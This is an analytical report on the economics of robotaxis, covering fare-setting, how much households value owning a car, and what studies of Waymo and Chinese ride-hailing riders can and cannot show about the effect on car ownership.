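A company that gets its costs down to 80 cents a mile could still charge much more. Suppose a city's occasional riders will buy 10 million miles a year at any fare up to $4 a mile, while its car owners will buy 100 million miles, but only at $1 or less. At $4, a company with no rivals earns $3.20 on each of 10 million miles, or $32 million. At $1, it earns 20 cents on each of 110 million miles, or $22 million, so it makes more money at the fare car owners won't pay.

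If its costs fall to 50 cents, the company earns $35 million at the high fare and $55 million at the low one, so it does better to charge less and attract car owners. A company with no competition could therefore keep fares high for some years after its costs had fallen enough for robotaxis to replace many private cars. If several companies competed, each could gain by undercutting the others, and fares might fall below a dollar even while costs were 80 cents.

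Smith and Wansley expect few competitors, because the largest company can spread its software costs over the most miles and has the shortest empty drives between passengers. Uber and Lyft already share most American cities. Their fares can't rise too far now because passengers can drive, take a taxi or catch a bus instead. Smith and Wansley worry about what would happen to fares if robotaxis drove those alternatives out of business.

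Competition from human drivers is still the main limit on robotaxi fares, but it limits them to around the price of an Uber, not the cost of owning a car. Waymo charged more than Uber and still carried 22% of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco in late 2025, so it had little need to cut fares to find passengers. According to an analysis by the data company Gridwise, described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. If many of them left, passengers would have fewer alternatives at busy times, and the limit on fares could weaken.

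Having two companies in a market doesn't guarantee that passengers find the best price either. Consumer Reports found that Uber and Lyft sold nearly identical rides at widely different rates, according to CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?*. As of early 2026, passengers in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Miami could order a Waymo only in Waymo's app, while those in Austin and Atlanta could order one only through Uber. Smith and Wansley want regulators to let any safe operator enter, to ban contracts that lock passengers or partners in, and to make rival networks available in one place. In case competition fails, they also want fares to be public and the same for every rider.

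A subscription would let an operator charge car owners less without cutting the fare for everyone else. In the invented city, a company with costs of 80 cents could charge occasional riders $4 and subscribers $1, and earn $52 million instead of $32 million. A rule requiring the same fare for every rider, though meant to protect passengers, could prevent this and might lead some people to keep driving their own cars.

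Waymo's subscription, launched in June 2026, is far from such an offer. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that Waymo Premier costs $29.99 a month and is open only to invited riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Members get priority when the app assigns cars, up to five free cancellations a month, and 10% of each fare back as credit. They have to spend $300 a month, or about 15 average rides, before the credit covers the fee. Miller (2026) was unimpressed in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*. The credit lowers the price of a $4.60 mile only to about $4.14.

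To compete with owning a car, a robotaxi plan would have to copy the way owners pay, with a large monthly fee and a low price per mile. At $500 a month and 30 cents a mile, someone who travelled 11,000 miles a year would pay $9,300, and each extra trip would cost about as much as driving their own car. The company would collect 85 cents a mile from that customer but only 60 cents from one who travelled 20,000 miles, and the people who travel most would be the most eager to join. It would probably have to cap the miles or exclude rush hour, which would make the plan less useful to commuters.

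Households would also have to trust the company not to raise the price after they sold their cars. Someone who used to drive an average new car 5,500 miles a year would break even on robotaxis at a fare of $1.84 a mile. A company without rivals could charge $1.80, leave that person about $220 a year better off, and keep the rest of the saving as profit. It might charge a little more than $1.84, because buying another car takes time and money.

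## Why might households keep a car even if robotaxis are cheap?

A household that would save money by switching to robotaxis may keep its car anyway, because a car is useful even when nobody is driving it. Survey estimates of what this is worth range from nothing to $6,500 a year. The value is probably lowest for a household's second car, since the first already does most of what a robotaxi can't. Households may also be able to buy self-driving cars one day, which could let a family manage with one car instead of two, or could make owning a car more attractive than it is now.

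### What a parked car provides

Households might keep a car because they know it will be there whenever they need it, even at three in the morning. Economists call the value of this *option value*, meaning what people will pay to be able to use something, apart from what they pay to use it. "Car ownership is a security blanket," Joanna Moody, who studied the subject at MIT, says in Streetsblog USA's *The Real Reason Why Drivers Are Convinced They Can’t Do Without Cars* (2020). Her examples are a sudden trip to hospital and a bus service that stops running. Robotaxis are hardest to get on the days when everybody wants one. Thousands of people open the app at once during a transit strike, and a storm may shut the service down, as storms did to Waymo's Bay Area service in November 2026.

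Owning a car is also convenient in everyday ways. *To own or not to own – that is the question* (Wadud and Chintakayala, 2021) mentions being able to leave a golf bag or child's scooter in the boot, keep a child seat fitted, and have a phone connect automatically. A parent who takes a toddler to a museum by robotaxi has to bring a child seat, fit it, carry it round the museum, and fit it again to go home.

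Households may keep a car for occasional long trips. Wadud and Chintakayala cite research showing that infrequent long trips, such as family holidays, strongly influence which car people buy. A household without a car can rent one, but this reduces the saving. If giving up the car saves $2,000 a year and the household rents for 20 days at $70, only $600 is left. People who tow boats have fewer alternatives, because robotaxi companies don't offer towing and many rental companies forbid it.

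A car can also display its owner's wealth or taste. Some research suggests that this matters less than it used to, especially to younger people, though many buyers still pay extra for a luxury brand.

An operator could imitate some of these advantages, for example by selling a guaranteed pickup within five minutes. But it would have to keep cars idle to meet the guarantee, and private ownership is expensive because cars sit idle.

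### How much money would it take?

Moody, Farr and colleagues estimated the value of these advantages in *The value of car ownership and use in the United States* (2021) by offering people hypothetical payments. They surveyed 4,022 people in Chicago, Dallas, Seattle and Washington in June and July 2020, according to Somers, in *Car access more than tripled in value during early COVID-19*. Each question asked people to choose between keeping their car and giving it up for a year in return for a sum that varied at random. The sums at which people changed their answer show what the car was worth to them. The average was $11,197 a year, while households spent about $9,300 a year on their cars.

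In another question, people could have free ride-hailing, available everywhere, for every trip they would have made by car. They still wanted about $6,500 to give up the car, according to Streetsblog USA. Free rides lowered the amount they wanted by only about $4,700, and 58% of the car's value to them had nothing to do with driving it. No robotaxi company could offer anything better than a free ride for every trip, so this result looks very unfavorable for operators.

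The fare that would persuade people to give up their cars depends on what they assumed about their bills when they asked for $6,500 to go a year without one. If they expected to keep paying for the loan and insurance, they left out a saving, because those bills would actually stop. The owner of an average new car would save about $8,500 a year in fixed costs. That is $2,000 more than the payment they asked for, enough to cover fares of 18 cents a mile over 11,000 miles. If they assumed the bills would stop, they wanted the $6,500 on top of the savings, and even free rides would not have persuaded them.

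The figure may also be too high for a household that is choosing its next car. People tend to ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. When an old car fails its final inspection, the household has already lost it and only has to decide how much a replacement is worth.

The date of the survey is another problem, because people had to recall in the first summer of the pandemic how they would have answered before it. Somers reports that they wanted $3,300 to give up their car for one month of the pandemic and $933 for a normal month. But $933 is a twelfth of the $11,197 they wanted for a year, so the comparison seems to be between an answer about one month and a twelfth of an answer about a whole year. People who give up a car for only a month have no time to rearrange their lives around its absence, and might ask for more than a twelfth of the yearly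 price even without a pandemic.

Wadud and Chintakayala got much lower values with a different method. They asked 800 people in London and Manchester to choose, three times each, between owning a self-driving car, riding alone in a robotaxi, and sharing a ride with strangers. Owning cost 90 to 110 pence a mile, riding alone 70 to 90, and sharing 50 to 70. Both kinds of ride also involved waits, which could be longer at busy times. People chose owning half the time, riding alone a third of the time, and sharing 17% of the time.

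The researchers used these choices to estimate how much people would pay to avoid a minute of waiting or delay. They attributed any preference not explained by waiting, delay or price to ownership itself. For women who owned a car and had free parking at home, this preference was worth 31 pence a mile, or about £2,020 a year at average English mileage.

| Respondents | Value of owning instead of riding alone in robotaxis, per year |
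|---|---|
| Women with a car and free parking | £2,020 |
| Women with a car but no free parking | No clear preference |
| Women without a car | No clear preference |
| Men with a car and free parking | No clear preference |
| Men with a car but no free parking | −£2,430 |
| Men without a car | −£2,800 |

A negative number means owning would have to be that much cheaper before the group was indifferent. Wadud and Chintakayala suggest that women valued ownership more because they more often combine errands, such as the school run and shopping, in one trip. Answers varied widely within each group, and only about 37% of men put a positive value on owning.

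The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers thought that quoting prices by the mile might have inflated it. They also noted that questions about ordinary trips might miss advantages that matter when people decide whether to own a car. Having a car for a holiday or an emergency is an obvious example.

Actual spending is better evidence. Wadud and Chintakayala describe an earlier study in which Wadud and Giulio Mattioli took cars from Britain's National Travel Survey and calculated what the same trips would have cost by Uber and similar services. Ride-hailing would have been cheaper for 217 of the cars, but their owners had kept them at an average extra cost of £2,516 a year. That is close to the £2,020, but these owners are an unusual group, because people who cared less about owning a car had good reason to sell theirs earlier. Some of the owners may also never have compared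 the costs.

If owning a car is worth $2,500 a year to a household beyond the trips it provides, robotaxis would have to charge less than about 84 cents a mile, rather than $1.06, for replacing the average new car to be worthwhile.

### Choosing a service that few people have tried

*User preferences regarding autonomous vehicles* (Haboucha, Ishaq and Shiftan, 2017) reports a survey of 721 people in Israel and North America, conducted before anyone could buy a driverless ride. Each question was based on the person's own commute, and they could keep driving their regular car, buy a self-driving one, or commute in shared self-driving cars. They kept the regular car in 44% of the choices. Even if the shared service were free, only 75% would have used it.

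People who refuse a free driverless ride to work probably do so more from fear of the technology than from love of owning a car. To keep that fear from affecting the answers in their own survey, Wadud and Chintakayala left out ordinary cars and had everyone choose some kind of self-driving car, either to own or to ride in. Their results therefore don't apply to people who would rather keep driving.

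Respondents in both surveys were also judging something that almost none of them had used. By early 2026, only 5% of American adults said they had ridden in a driverless car, according to *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026). The British researchers showed people a short video first, but a video can't convey what it is like to wait in the rain, or to have fifty rides in a row arrive on time.

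Familiarity with a service seems to matter a good deal when people predict whether they would own a car. Judging by what happened in Austin, Uber and Lyft riders predicted fairly well how many of them would buy a car if the apps disappeared. But they already knew the service, and imagining life without it is easier than imagining life with a service they have never seen.

It is hard to say whether surveys overstate or understate demand for robotaxis. Fear tends to fade as people see their neighbours arrive home safely, which would make the surveys too pessimistic. But people may accept a twelve-minute wait on a questionnaire and find it infuriating when they have to get to work. They also answer in a few seconds about a single commute, while the decision to keep a car covers several years and usually involves a partner.

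### Second cars and only cars

A household can give up a second car more easily than its only car, because it can still keep child seats in the remaining car and use it for holidays and emergencies.

Moody and colleagues asked people only about their primary car, so their $6,500 estimate is probably too high for the car a household uses least.

Households with more than one car are very common in the United States. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) includes a table of figures for the Sacramento region of California, which has about 878,000 households.

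| Cars in the household | Share of households | Number of households |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 55,000 |
| One | 31.2% | 274,000 |
| Two or more | 62.5% | 549,000 |

Similarly, a little under 60% of the roughly 130 million US households, or more than 70 million, have two or more vehicles, according to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

If every Sacramento household with at least two cars gave up one, the region would lose 549,000 cars, and every household that has a car now would still have one. That is at most 40% of the cars owned by the households in the table, which total at least 1.37 million. Robotaxis could therefore remove a large share of a region's cars without any household giving up its only car, but they could not remove nine in ten that way.

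But many of these second cars are in the suburbs, where passengers wait longest. Wadud and Chintakayala expect people in suburban and rural areas to keep preferring ownership for this reason. Somers reports that the people most willing to give up their primary car included those who drove little and those in one-car households with an urban postcode. They presumably had shops, buses and trains nearby.

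The households that could most easily spare a car are often not the ones that would get the best robotaxi service. Early fleets will probably persuade some city households to give up their only car.

Having a car for every driver in the household also encourages people to drive. Meshkani, Djavadian and Farooq (2021), in *Demand for shared mobility to replace private mobility*, simulated 15 minutes of the morning rush in downtown Toronto, with travellers choosing between private and shared self-driving cars. In their formula for how people choose, a household with a car for every licence holder has about three times the odds of using its own car as one where two licence holders share a car. This estimate is rough, because the formula seems to be based on only about 62 recorded choices. Trips by private car fell by 10% over seven simulated days, from 2,807 to 2,518, but the simulation left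 car ownership unchanged, so the fall reflects trips moving to shared cars, not households selling their cars.

### A chauffeur for a week

A household with its own self-driving car could need one car instead of two. The car could take one parent to the office, drive home empty, take the other to the dentist, and pick up the first parent at five. It would drive more miles, though, many of them with nobody inside.

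According to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*, some surveys predicted that self-driving cars would raise the distance driven by a few per cent, and others by more than 90%. Mustapha Harb, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a better method. His adviser, Joan Walker, suggested hiring chauffeurs, since a chauffeured car, like a self-driving one, can run errands and return home without its owner.

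Harb and colleagues gave chauffeurs to 43 households in the Sacramento region between August 2019 and March 2020. Each chauffeur drove one of the household's own cars for 60 hours a week. Most households had the service for one week, and nine for two. The households still paid for petrol, parking and tolls, as they would with a self-driving car. Trackers in every car and an app on the adults' phones recorded the households' travel during the experiment and in the weeks before and after it.

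| Measure | Change while the household had a chauffeur |
|---|---|
| Miles driven in all vehicles | +60% |
| Miles driven in the chauffeur's car | +114% |
| Miles driven in the household's other cars | −53% |
| Trips by all means of travel | +25% |
| Public transport trips | −70% |
| Ride-hailing trips | −55% |

The chauffeur was alone in the car for nearly half of the extra miles, mostly while driving to pick someone up or going home. One chauffeur drove a 45-mile round trip to get food.

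The 53% fall in the use of households' other cars is the strongest hint that they could manage with fewer. Some households stopped using their other cars, and one participant expected to need one car instead of two if driverless cars arrived. But no household sold a car, and a week is too short to show whether any would. Families with children would find it hardest to manage with fewer cars. They cut the use of their other cars by only 19%, compared with 62% in households without children, probably because they had less room to take turns using one car around school and work.

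A household that did switch could own fewer cars but add more traffic. If it had two cars that each covered 10,000 miles a year, and its driving rose by 60%, one self-driving car replacing both would cover 32,000 miles a year. If that car lasted 200,000 miles, it would wear out in a little over six years.

The increase in driving was largest for people who had been unable to travel as they wished. Retired households drove 121% more, and families with children 18% more. One person with a disability, who couldn't drive, had been commuting by public transport. With a chauffeur, their commute took half as long.

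The 60% increase is uncertain. It may be too high because people knew that the chauffeur would soon leave, and some took trips to San Francisco while they could. Without trips that began or ended outside the region, the increase was 44%. But 70% of participants thought they would have used the car more without a stranger in it, so the figure may also be too low. One cancelled a late-night outing because they needed the chauffeur early the next morning. The group was also unusually keen on self-driving cars. Only 43 of the 862 households invited completed the experiment, and two thirds of participants said they couldn't wait for the technology.

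In an October 2025 Gallup poll, reported in James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, 19% of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car if such cars became widely available within 20 years, while 73% said they would prefer a car that they drive themselves. The share who would own or lease one was also 19% in 2018, although the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31% between 2018 and 2025. People who had ridden in a driverless car seemed more likely to want one, but they may have taken the ride because they already liked the idea.

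Ride-hailing trips also fell by more than half in the chauffeur experiment. Someone whose own car can drop them at a restaurant and park itself has little reason to hire a robotaxi. Private self-driving cars might therefore reduce the number of cars and still take customers away from robotaxis.

### Renting out a self-driving car

A household could also send its car out to carry paying passengers. Li and Zardini modelled how much owners might earn and when renting out cars this way would raise or lower the number of cars.

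In the model, everyone values an hour of travel in their own car at $37.50. If a self-driving car costs $41.72 a day, $10 more than AAA's 2025 average for an ordinary new car, and nobody can rent out a car, then owning one is worth the cost only for people who travel more than 67 minutes a day, and about 34% of the population owns one.

If owners can rent out their cars, passengers pay $18.75 an hour. At the 25 miles an hour that Li and Zardini use to value travel, that is 75 cents a mile, about a sixth of what Waymo charges. The platform keeps a quarter of the fare and running the car costs $6 an hour, so the owner clears about $8 for each hour with a passenger. A car that carries passengers for 5.2 hours a day covers its whole cost. Above that, even somebody who hardly travels can profit by buying a car just to rent it out. Li and Zardini call such people investment owners.

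Light travellers therefore buy cars for the income, while some fairly heavy travellers give theirs up. In one version, where all travel takes place within a 12-hour day, the share of people who own a car falls from 34.4% to 22.9%. About 24% of the population gives up a car, and 12.4% buys one to rent out. Each new rental car displaces about 1.9 private ones, far fewer than ten, partly because rental cars also carry people who never owned a car.

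Whether ownership rises or falls depends on which group is larger, which depends heavily on how much people's travel times overlap. Li and Zardini tested the effect of this overlap by compressing all travel into shorter parts of the day.

| Hours over which people spread their travel | Effect of renting on the number of owners |
|---|---|
| 24 | Falls if self-driving cars cost little more than ordinary ones; rises in dense areas if they cost much more |
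| 12 | Falls in most places |
| 8 | Falls, but a rental market exists only in dense areas with cheap cars |
| 4 | No rental market |

Expensive cars can lead to more owners because few people buy one for their own use, so there are few to rent and each is rented often. The high earnings per car then attract buyers who would not otherwise have owned one.

The platform's choices also affect ownership. A higher fare makes renting more expensive and owning more profitable, so it raises ownership in places that already have enough cars. A promise to return cars promptly when their owners want them also raises ownership. In a dense area with expensive cars, this promise changed the effect on ownership from a fall of about 2.6 percentage points to a rise of about three. The terms that earned the platform the most money did not reduce ownership in any of the experiments, and they raised it by about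 six points when a self-driving car cost $30 a day more than an ordinary one.

A city that tried to reduce the number of cars could also end up increasing car ownership. When Li and Zardini limited the hours for which owners could rent out their cars, the robotaxi service often got worse and people went back to owning cars. In one case, ownership rose by about 14 percentage points.

The model values a car almost entirely for the time its owner spends travelling in it, so it is a poor guide to the total number of cars. Even at an ordinary car's price, and with every other way of getting around worth nothing, its formula predicts that only about half of people would own one. The United States has about 75 cars for every 100 residents, including children. The owners the model leaves out may well be people who keep a car mainly to have it available.

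People who keep child seats or a golf bag in the car would probably rent it out less readily than Li and Zardini's model predicts, because they would have to empty it before each rental. The model includes a penalty for owners whose car is busy when they want it back, but it assumes that they want it at random times. In practice, owners and passengers would both want cars in the evening rush hour. Li and Zardini acknowledge that this kind of overlap would make it harder for owners to get their cars back than they calculated.

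Tesla is the company most openly planning such a network, but it is behind schedule. In July 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Tesla would start adding cars it doesn't own to its robotaxi service in 2026, according to a Fortune report that Li and Zardini cite. By October 2026, Electrek was reporting that Tesla had delayed its unsupervised driving software to the second quarter of 2027. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla had begun selling its Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, to "select" customers. Because it has two seats, the Cybercab suits someone buying it as an investment better than a family.

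Tesla does have one advantage over a new platform. In the model, a rental market can always fail to start, because owners won't offer cars until there are passengers, who won't come until there are cars. Tesla already runs its own robotaxis, so its customers' cars would join a service that has riders. But Electrek also reported that the unsupervised software would work only inside Tesla's robotaxi zones, so owners who live outside one could not send their cars out to earn money or have them drive themselves home from the office.

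## What do the cities that already have robotaxis show?

In cities with robotaxis, people who try one go on to take slightly more rides. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether those people, or their cities, own fewer cars as a result. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix since 2020, and opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. Riders have therefore had time to form habits, but most households there have not yet had to replace a car.

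Anthony Perez, Waymo's policy manager for the northeastern United States, said in April that the company wanted to get people out of their personal vehicles. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reported that Waymo offered no proof that this was happening.

### Riders who got a robotaxi almost by chance

*Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, is the best-designed study of riders. It used the records of a large ride-hailing platform that introduced robotaxis in one district of a major Chinese city in May 2022, at about the price of an ordinary ride. Customers there could request a human driver, a robotaxi, or both at once. If they chose both, the platform's matching system picked the car without considering who the customer was. The study compared 5,813 customers who got at least one robotaxi ride over the next four months with 9,407 who requested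 one but never got it.

Before the launch, ride counts moved in parallel for people who later rode in a robotaxi and those who did not. Afterwards, the robotaxi riders took 0.175 more rides a week than the others, a rise of 23.2%. About two fifths of the increase came from rides for which they had not selected the robotaxi option.

The percentage sounds large because these customers took few rides to begin with, about three every four weeks. An extra 0.175 rides a week is about nine a year, while a private car makes about 1,100 trips a year.

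Some of the nine probably came from rival apps. Customers who also booked through Gaode, a mapping app that passes requests to several platforms, shifted towards this platform's own app inside the robotaxi district and away from it elsewhere. Customers who seemed to use only this platform's app took 0.155 more rides a week, on more days and from more places, so part of the rise looks like new use of ride-hailing. But Shen and colleagues could not observe use of every rival app, so some of these customers may have been switching too.

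The groups were also less random than the individual rides, because someone who asks for a robotaxi 20 times is much more likely to get one than someone who asks once. A customer who started a job in the district that June would tend to land in the robotaxi group, and their extra rides to work would look like an effect of the robotaxi. One of the team's checks reduces this problem by pairing each robotaxi rider with a similar customer who asked in the same week and got a human driver. The rise in that check was 0.25 rides a week, so the finding that riders took more rides is probably right. The evidence for extra rides with human drivers is weaker. The increase was only 0.017 a week across the whole area compared with similar customers who had never requested a robotaxi, which could easily be chance.

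### Receipts from Uber customers who tried Waymo

The American evidence is thinner. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses emailed receipts from established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. YipitData sells this kind of analysis. The study compares 268 customers who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never did.

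| Average Uber, Lyft and Waymo rides per person | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using Waymo | 22.8 | 25.3 | +2.5 |
| Never used Waymo | 12.9 | 11.4 | −1.5 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives four extra rides in six months, or about 0.15 a week. That is close to the Chinese figure, but the two studies count different things and the match may be a coincidence.

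Uber trips fell by 13.8% among the people who took up Waymo and by 13.2% among those who didn't, so there is no sign that Waymo took these customers' trips from Uber. In the receipts, the Waymo users' Uber trips fell from 18.6 to about 16, which leaves roughly nine rides for Lyft and Waymo together. So they took at most about nine Waymo rides in half a year, or one every three weeks.

These people chose to try Waymo, and they had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than the others. Someone whose car has just died needs more rides and is also more likely to download a new app. In that case, losing the car led to the Waymo rides, but a researcher who saw only the receipts would conclude the reverse. YipitData itself describes the results as associations.

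### Why more rides don't show fewer cars

Neither dataset records whether anyone owns a car, and a modest rise in rides is compatible with very different numbers of cars given up. The 5,813 Chinese customers together took about 1,020 extra rides a week. If households that gave up a car moved all 21 of its weekly trips to the platform, 48 households would account for the entire rise. If they took only five rides a week and otherwise walked or caught the bus, it would take about 200 households, or 3.5% of the group. It is just as possible that no household gave up a car and each customer took one more ride every six weeks.

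There seems to be no published survey of how robotaxi riders would otherwise have travelled, but there is a good one for Uber and Lyft. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, used an app to follow the trips of 9,600 people in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego. According to the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, more than half of the Uber and Lyft rides replaced greener travel or were extra trips, much as in the surveys that Diao and colleagues cited. If robotaxi passengers are similar, fewer than half of their rides replace a drive.

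Some of the remaining rides replace other ride-hailing trips. Tidmarsh reported that Los Angeles drivers have worked less since Waymo arrived, which suggests this, although the receipts do not. The effect across California can't be very large yet. Donnelly (2025) put Uber and Lyft at roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month in the state, so Waymo's 1.5 million rides in September would be about 6% of that total even if every one had replaced an Uber or Lyft trip. Tourists also take some of Waymo's rides. Waymo (2025) promotes its appeal to out-of-town visitors in San Francisco, who might skip a rental car but have no car there to sell.

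Two small trials in Phoenix measured how participants felt. Arizona State University's *ASU transportation study supports expanded autonomous vehicle use* (2021) reported that older and disabled residents who had used Waymo for six months found it safe and convenient, and sometimes better than a taxi. In summer 2026, researchers followed 30 teenagers with summer jobs and gave half of them free Waymo rides. Those with rides took about 36 each, and their stress about getting to work fell by half, according to Herger (2026), in *Study*. Most of the teenagers' trips probably replaced a lift from a parent, so robotaxis very likely reduced private driving. But each parent presumably still had the car, and the teenagers did not pay the fares, which averaged $16.50.

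Research in Wuhan, one of Baidu's main robotaxi cities, examines the choices people say they would make. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) asked people to choose between hypothetical trips, and drew on 211 online responses from March 2025 and on-site interviews.

### How many people have ridden in one

Riders are still a small minority, though surveys disagree about how small. Bishop's figure of 5% of American adults comes from the Pew Research Center. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* (2026) found 7% in the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a national travel survey. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports 4%, and UPI's *Gallup* reports about 10%. In Los Angeles County, the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year.

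| Survey | When | People asked | What they were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in UPI | October 2025 | US adults | Whether they had ever ridden in one | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center (2026) | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | "Do you ever ride in a driverless car" | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?" | 7% |
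| USC Schaeffer Center | February–May 2026 | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | Which kinds of transport they had used in the past year | 5% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Whether they would want to ride in one | 4% ("I already have") |

The number of people who have ever ridden can hardly fall, yet the oldest poll has the highest share, so the differences must come mainly from the surveys themselves. Pew's margin of error for a share as small as 5% is under one point, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 5% and 7%. Differences in wording are a more likely explanation. Someone who took one Waymo ride on holiday has "ridden in an autonomous vehicle" but may not feel that they "ever ride" in one. For the 7% figure, the researchers also asked only people who had seen such a car, as Batur and Pendyala note in another version of their brief. YouGov offered "I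 already have" as one answer to a question about what people wanted, and some past riders may have chosen "definitely would" instead.

All the national figures look too high. Seven per cent of American adults is about 19 million people. Waymo sold 15 million rides in 2025 and had probably sold 20 to 25 million in total by the time of these surveys. Even if some cars carried two people, 19 million riders would have averaged only one or two trips each, yet many of the rides went to regular customers. Some respondents were probably thinking of a Tesla using its driver-assistance software, or a demonstration shuttle.

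The Los Angeles result supports this suspicion. Waymo operates there but not in most of the country, so the share of riders should be well above the national 5%, but it is the same. The Los Angeles question left less room for confusion because it asked about a ride service like Waymo in a list with buses and Uber. It also covered only the past year. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that Waymo did not serve the major airports, the San Fernando and San Gabriel valleys or most of the rest of the county. In the Los Angeles survey, 28% had used Uber or Lyft and 91% had travelled in a private vehicle.

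None of these surveys can be used to estimate how robotaxis affect car ownership. Five per cent of 1,280 is 64 people, too few to show much about their car ownership. The national samples contain several hundred riders, but riders differ from other people in ways that affect how many cars they own. In the Heartbeat survey, 12.6% of people in the highest-income households had ridden in a robotaxi, compared with 3.4% in the lowest, and 12.8% of those aged 25 to 44 had, compared with 1.1% of those over 65. Higher income raises car ownership, and living in a dense city, where Waymo operates, lowers it. Riders could therefore own more or fewer cars than non-riders even if robotaxis had no effect on ownership.

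In the Heartbeat survey, only 16% of people felt comfortable sharing a driverless car with strangers, compared with 25% for riding alone. The highest simulated replacement ratios depend on such pooled rides.

### What a decisive study would need

Comparing the number of cars before and after Waymo's arrival would show as little about its effect as it did for Uber, because too much else was changing. San Francisco's population fell by 8.2% between 2019 and 2023, from 881,549 to 808,988, according to the *San Francisco Transportation Plan 2050+* (2025) from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). The number of cars could have dropped for that reason alone. Street traffic then rose by 5% between 2023 and 2025, according to SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025), while ridership on BART, the regional rail system, was still at 44% of its pre-pandemic level.

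A better study would use difference-in-differences to compare neighbourhoods that gained Waymo's service with similar ones that gained it later. It would use yearly private car registrations in each neighbourhood since about 2015, excluding cars that belong to Waymo or other fleets. Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo opened in September 2026, are useful comparisons for San Francisco up to that date. Places that Waymo has no plans to enter are worse comparisons, because the company picks dense and fairly prosperous areas.

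Local policy could still distort the comparison, for example if a city raised its parking charges in the year Waymo arrived. Li and Zardini face the same problem in their model, where a tax on owning cars lowers ownership with or without sharing. They therefore compare each taxed market that has sharing with an identical one that doesn't. Real cities have no identical counterparts, so researchers would have to look for places that made similar policy changes without robotaxis.

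The study would also have to follow households when they move. If people without cars move into neighbourhoods with good robotaxi service, car ownership falls there and rises elsewhere.

### How small an effect could it find?

At today's fleet sizes, a study could detect only a large effect of robotaxis on car ownership. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. Ward and colleagues' study of Uber and Lyft had a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, so it could be expected to detect a change of about 1% in car ownership. It included 224 urban areas with the service. Waymo is in only about 15, so the standard error would be roughly four times as large, and the smallest detectable change would be 3% or 4%. The Bay Area has around 5 million private cars and at least 1,200 Waymos. A 3% fall there would be 150,000 cars,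 or 125 for each Waymo, which nobody expects.

Looking only at neighbourhoods inside the service area makes much smaller changes in car ownership detectable. Suppose researchers compare 400 neighbourhoods with robotaxis to 400 without, and car ownership in a neighbourhood typically drifts by 5% over the period for unrelated reasons. They could then detect a fall of about 1%. But neighbourhoods in the same city share rents, employers and petrol prices, so each group of 400 may provide only as much information as 50 independent neighbourhoods. The smallest detectable fall would then be nearer 3%.

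The implications for the replacement ratio depend on the number of private cars per robotaxi. The Los Angeles service area probably has about 1,000 private cars per robotaxi. The city of San Francisco may have about 400, if 1,000 Waymos operate among its roughly 400,000 private cars. Both figures are rough guesses.

| Private cars per robotaxi | Ratio that would cause a 1% fall | Ratio that would cause a 3% fall |
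|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Los Angeles now) | 10 | 30 |
| 400 (San Francisco now) | 4 | 12 |
| 100 (San Francisco with about four times as many robotaxis) | 1 | 3 |

A study of San Francisco today could perhaps distinguish a ratio of ten private cars replaced per robotaxi from zero, but it would miss a ratio of 1.5, like the one in Alderby. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and spreads them as it does now, a study might be able to detect a ratio of one.

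The task is harder because households may take years to respond. If they keep a car for eight years and reconsider owning one only when it needs replacing, about three in ten San Francisco cars have come up for replacement since June 2024. A robotaxi that would eventually replace ten cars would have replaced about three so far, and the study would probably find no effect.

Researchers could get an answer sooner by tracking whether households replace their cars instead of counting all the cars they own. State registration records show when a household's car leaves the road and whether another takes its place. Suppose households keep each car for eight years, and robotaxis lead one household in 100 not to replace it. The total number of cars would fall by only an eighth of a per cent in the first year and take eight years to fall by the full 1%, but the share of cars that households replace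 would drop by one percentage point at once. This method needs records for individual households, which states restrict more tightly than neighbourhood totals.

Registrations show only what people do at today's fares, but an experiment could test lower ones. Waymo, or a city, could find households whose car has just failed or whose lease is ending, and offer half of them, chosen at random, rides at a dollar a mile for two years. If 85% of the households with the offer bought a car, compared with 90% of the others, about 700 households in each group would be enough to detect the difference. With fares at $4.60 a mile and 1,500 miles of rides a year per household, the discount would cost about $7.5 million over the two years. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost about three times that amount each day in the third quarter.
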